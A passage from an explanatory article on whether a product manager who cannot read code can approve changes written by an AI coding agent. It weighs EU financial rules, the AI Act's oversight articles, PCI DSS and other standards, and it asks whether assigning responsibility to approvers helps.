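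Financial firms in the EU have a more specific duty. The detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, require the function that approves a software change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it. The rules on developing systems also cover, in proportion to risk, systems that staff build outside the IT department, such as an app that a bank's marketing manager builds with AI. But a compliance officer who can't read the app's code could still meet the independence requirement.

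### The AI Act's rule on automation bias

The wording of the EU AI Act seems the most relevant to non-expert approval. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

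That rule covers only high-risk systems, which include AI used for purposes such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Writing ordinary business software is not one of the listed purposes. If the rule did apply to code review, the product manager could not be the only person overseeing the agent that wrote the invoice page.

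The distinction still matters when a company uses a coding agent to build a high-risk system. Suppose an agent writes a program that uses AI to rank job applicants. Article 14 requires that the recruiter using the rankings be able to question and override them, but it doesn't cover the person who merges the program's code. Other articles require the provider to have procedures for verifying and testing the system, but they don't set qualifications for whoever approves a pull request.

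The Act's 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, with another year for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Neither timetable affects ordinary code review, because Article 14 doesn't cover it.

For a product manager who can't read code, the main rules work out like this:

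| Rule | Force | Is the manager's approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, manual review | Contract | Yes, if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the code and the manager is neither author nor reviewer |
| PCI DSS, automated review | Contract | Possibly, if the manager is authorized and the tools' review meets the standard |
| Canadian guidance | Advice | Probably, for low-risk tools |
| NIST framework | Advice | Possibly, if the code has had a sound examination |
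| Home Office standard | Internal rule | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law | It doesn't specify an approver, but the product must be secure |
| EU financial rules | Law | Only if the manager's function is independent of the change |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law | It doesn't cover approval of code |

### Does making someone responsible help?

A company can also make whoever prompts the AI responsible for the result. The Canadian Centre and *AI Insights* both hold users responsible, while the Home Office holds the whole team responsible.

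Such a rule may lead people to prepare a change better, ask an engineer for help or decide not to submit it, because they know they will have to deal with the consequences. It also discourages them from leaving reviewers to work out what a change is for. When something breaks, everyone knows whom to call first, even if that person can't repair the code.

But holding approvers responsible doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Bonuses didn't stop the marketers in Virk and Liu's study from missing serious flaws, or help the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The bonuses were small, and people might try harder if they could lose their jobs, but extra effort is little help to a product manager who doesn't know what to test.

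Formally transferring responsibility can achieve little. Lovable holds customers responsible for protecting their applications' data, which may affect who is to blame but didn't prevent the inadequate access rules that Palmer found. Heavy personal blame could make things worse if employees respond by hiding problems or not labeling code as AI-written.

Responsibility is more useful when it covers something the person can judge. The product manager can reasonably answer for stating who should see an invoice, disclosing that the page uses customer data, and getting a qualified review before release. The engineer can answer for the code. Whoever allowed the manager to merge without that review should answer for that decision, since they could have prevented the problem by changing the settings. epilot made such a change when it left merging to engineers.

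The manager also needs the power to delay a release. If a department head insists on launching the invoice page today and no engineer is free, a manager who can't refuse is responsible in name only. The AI Act's combination of competence, training and authority is a good model, though the law doesn't require it for code.
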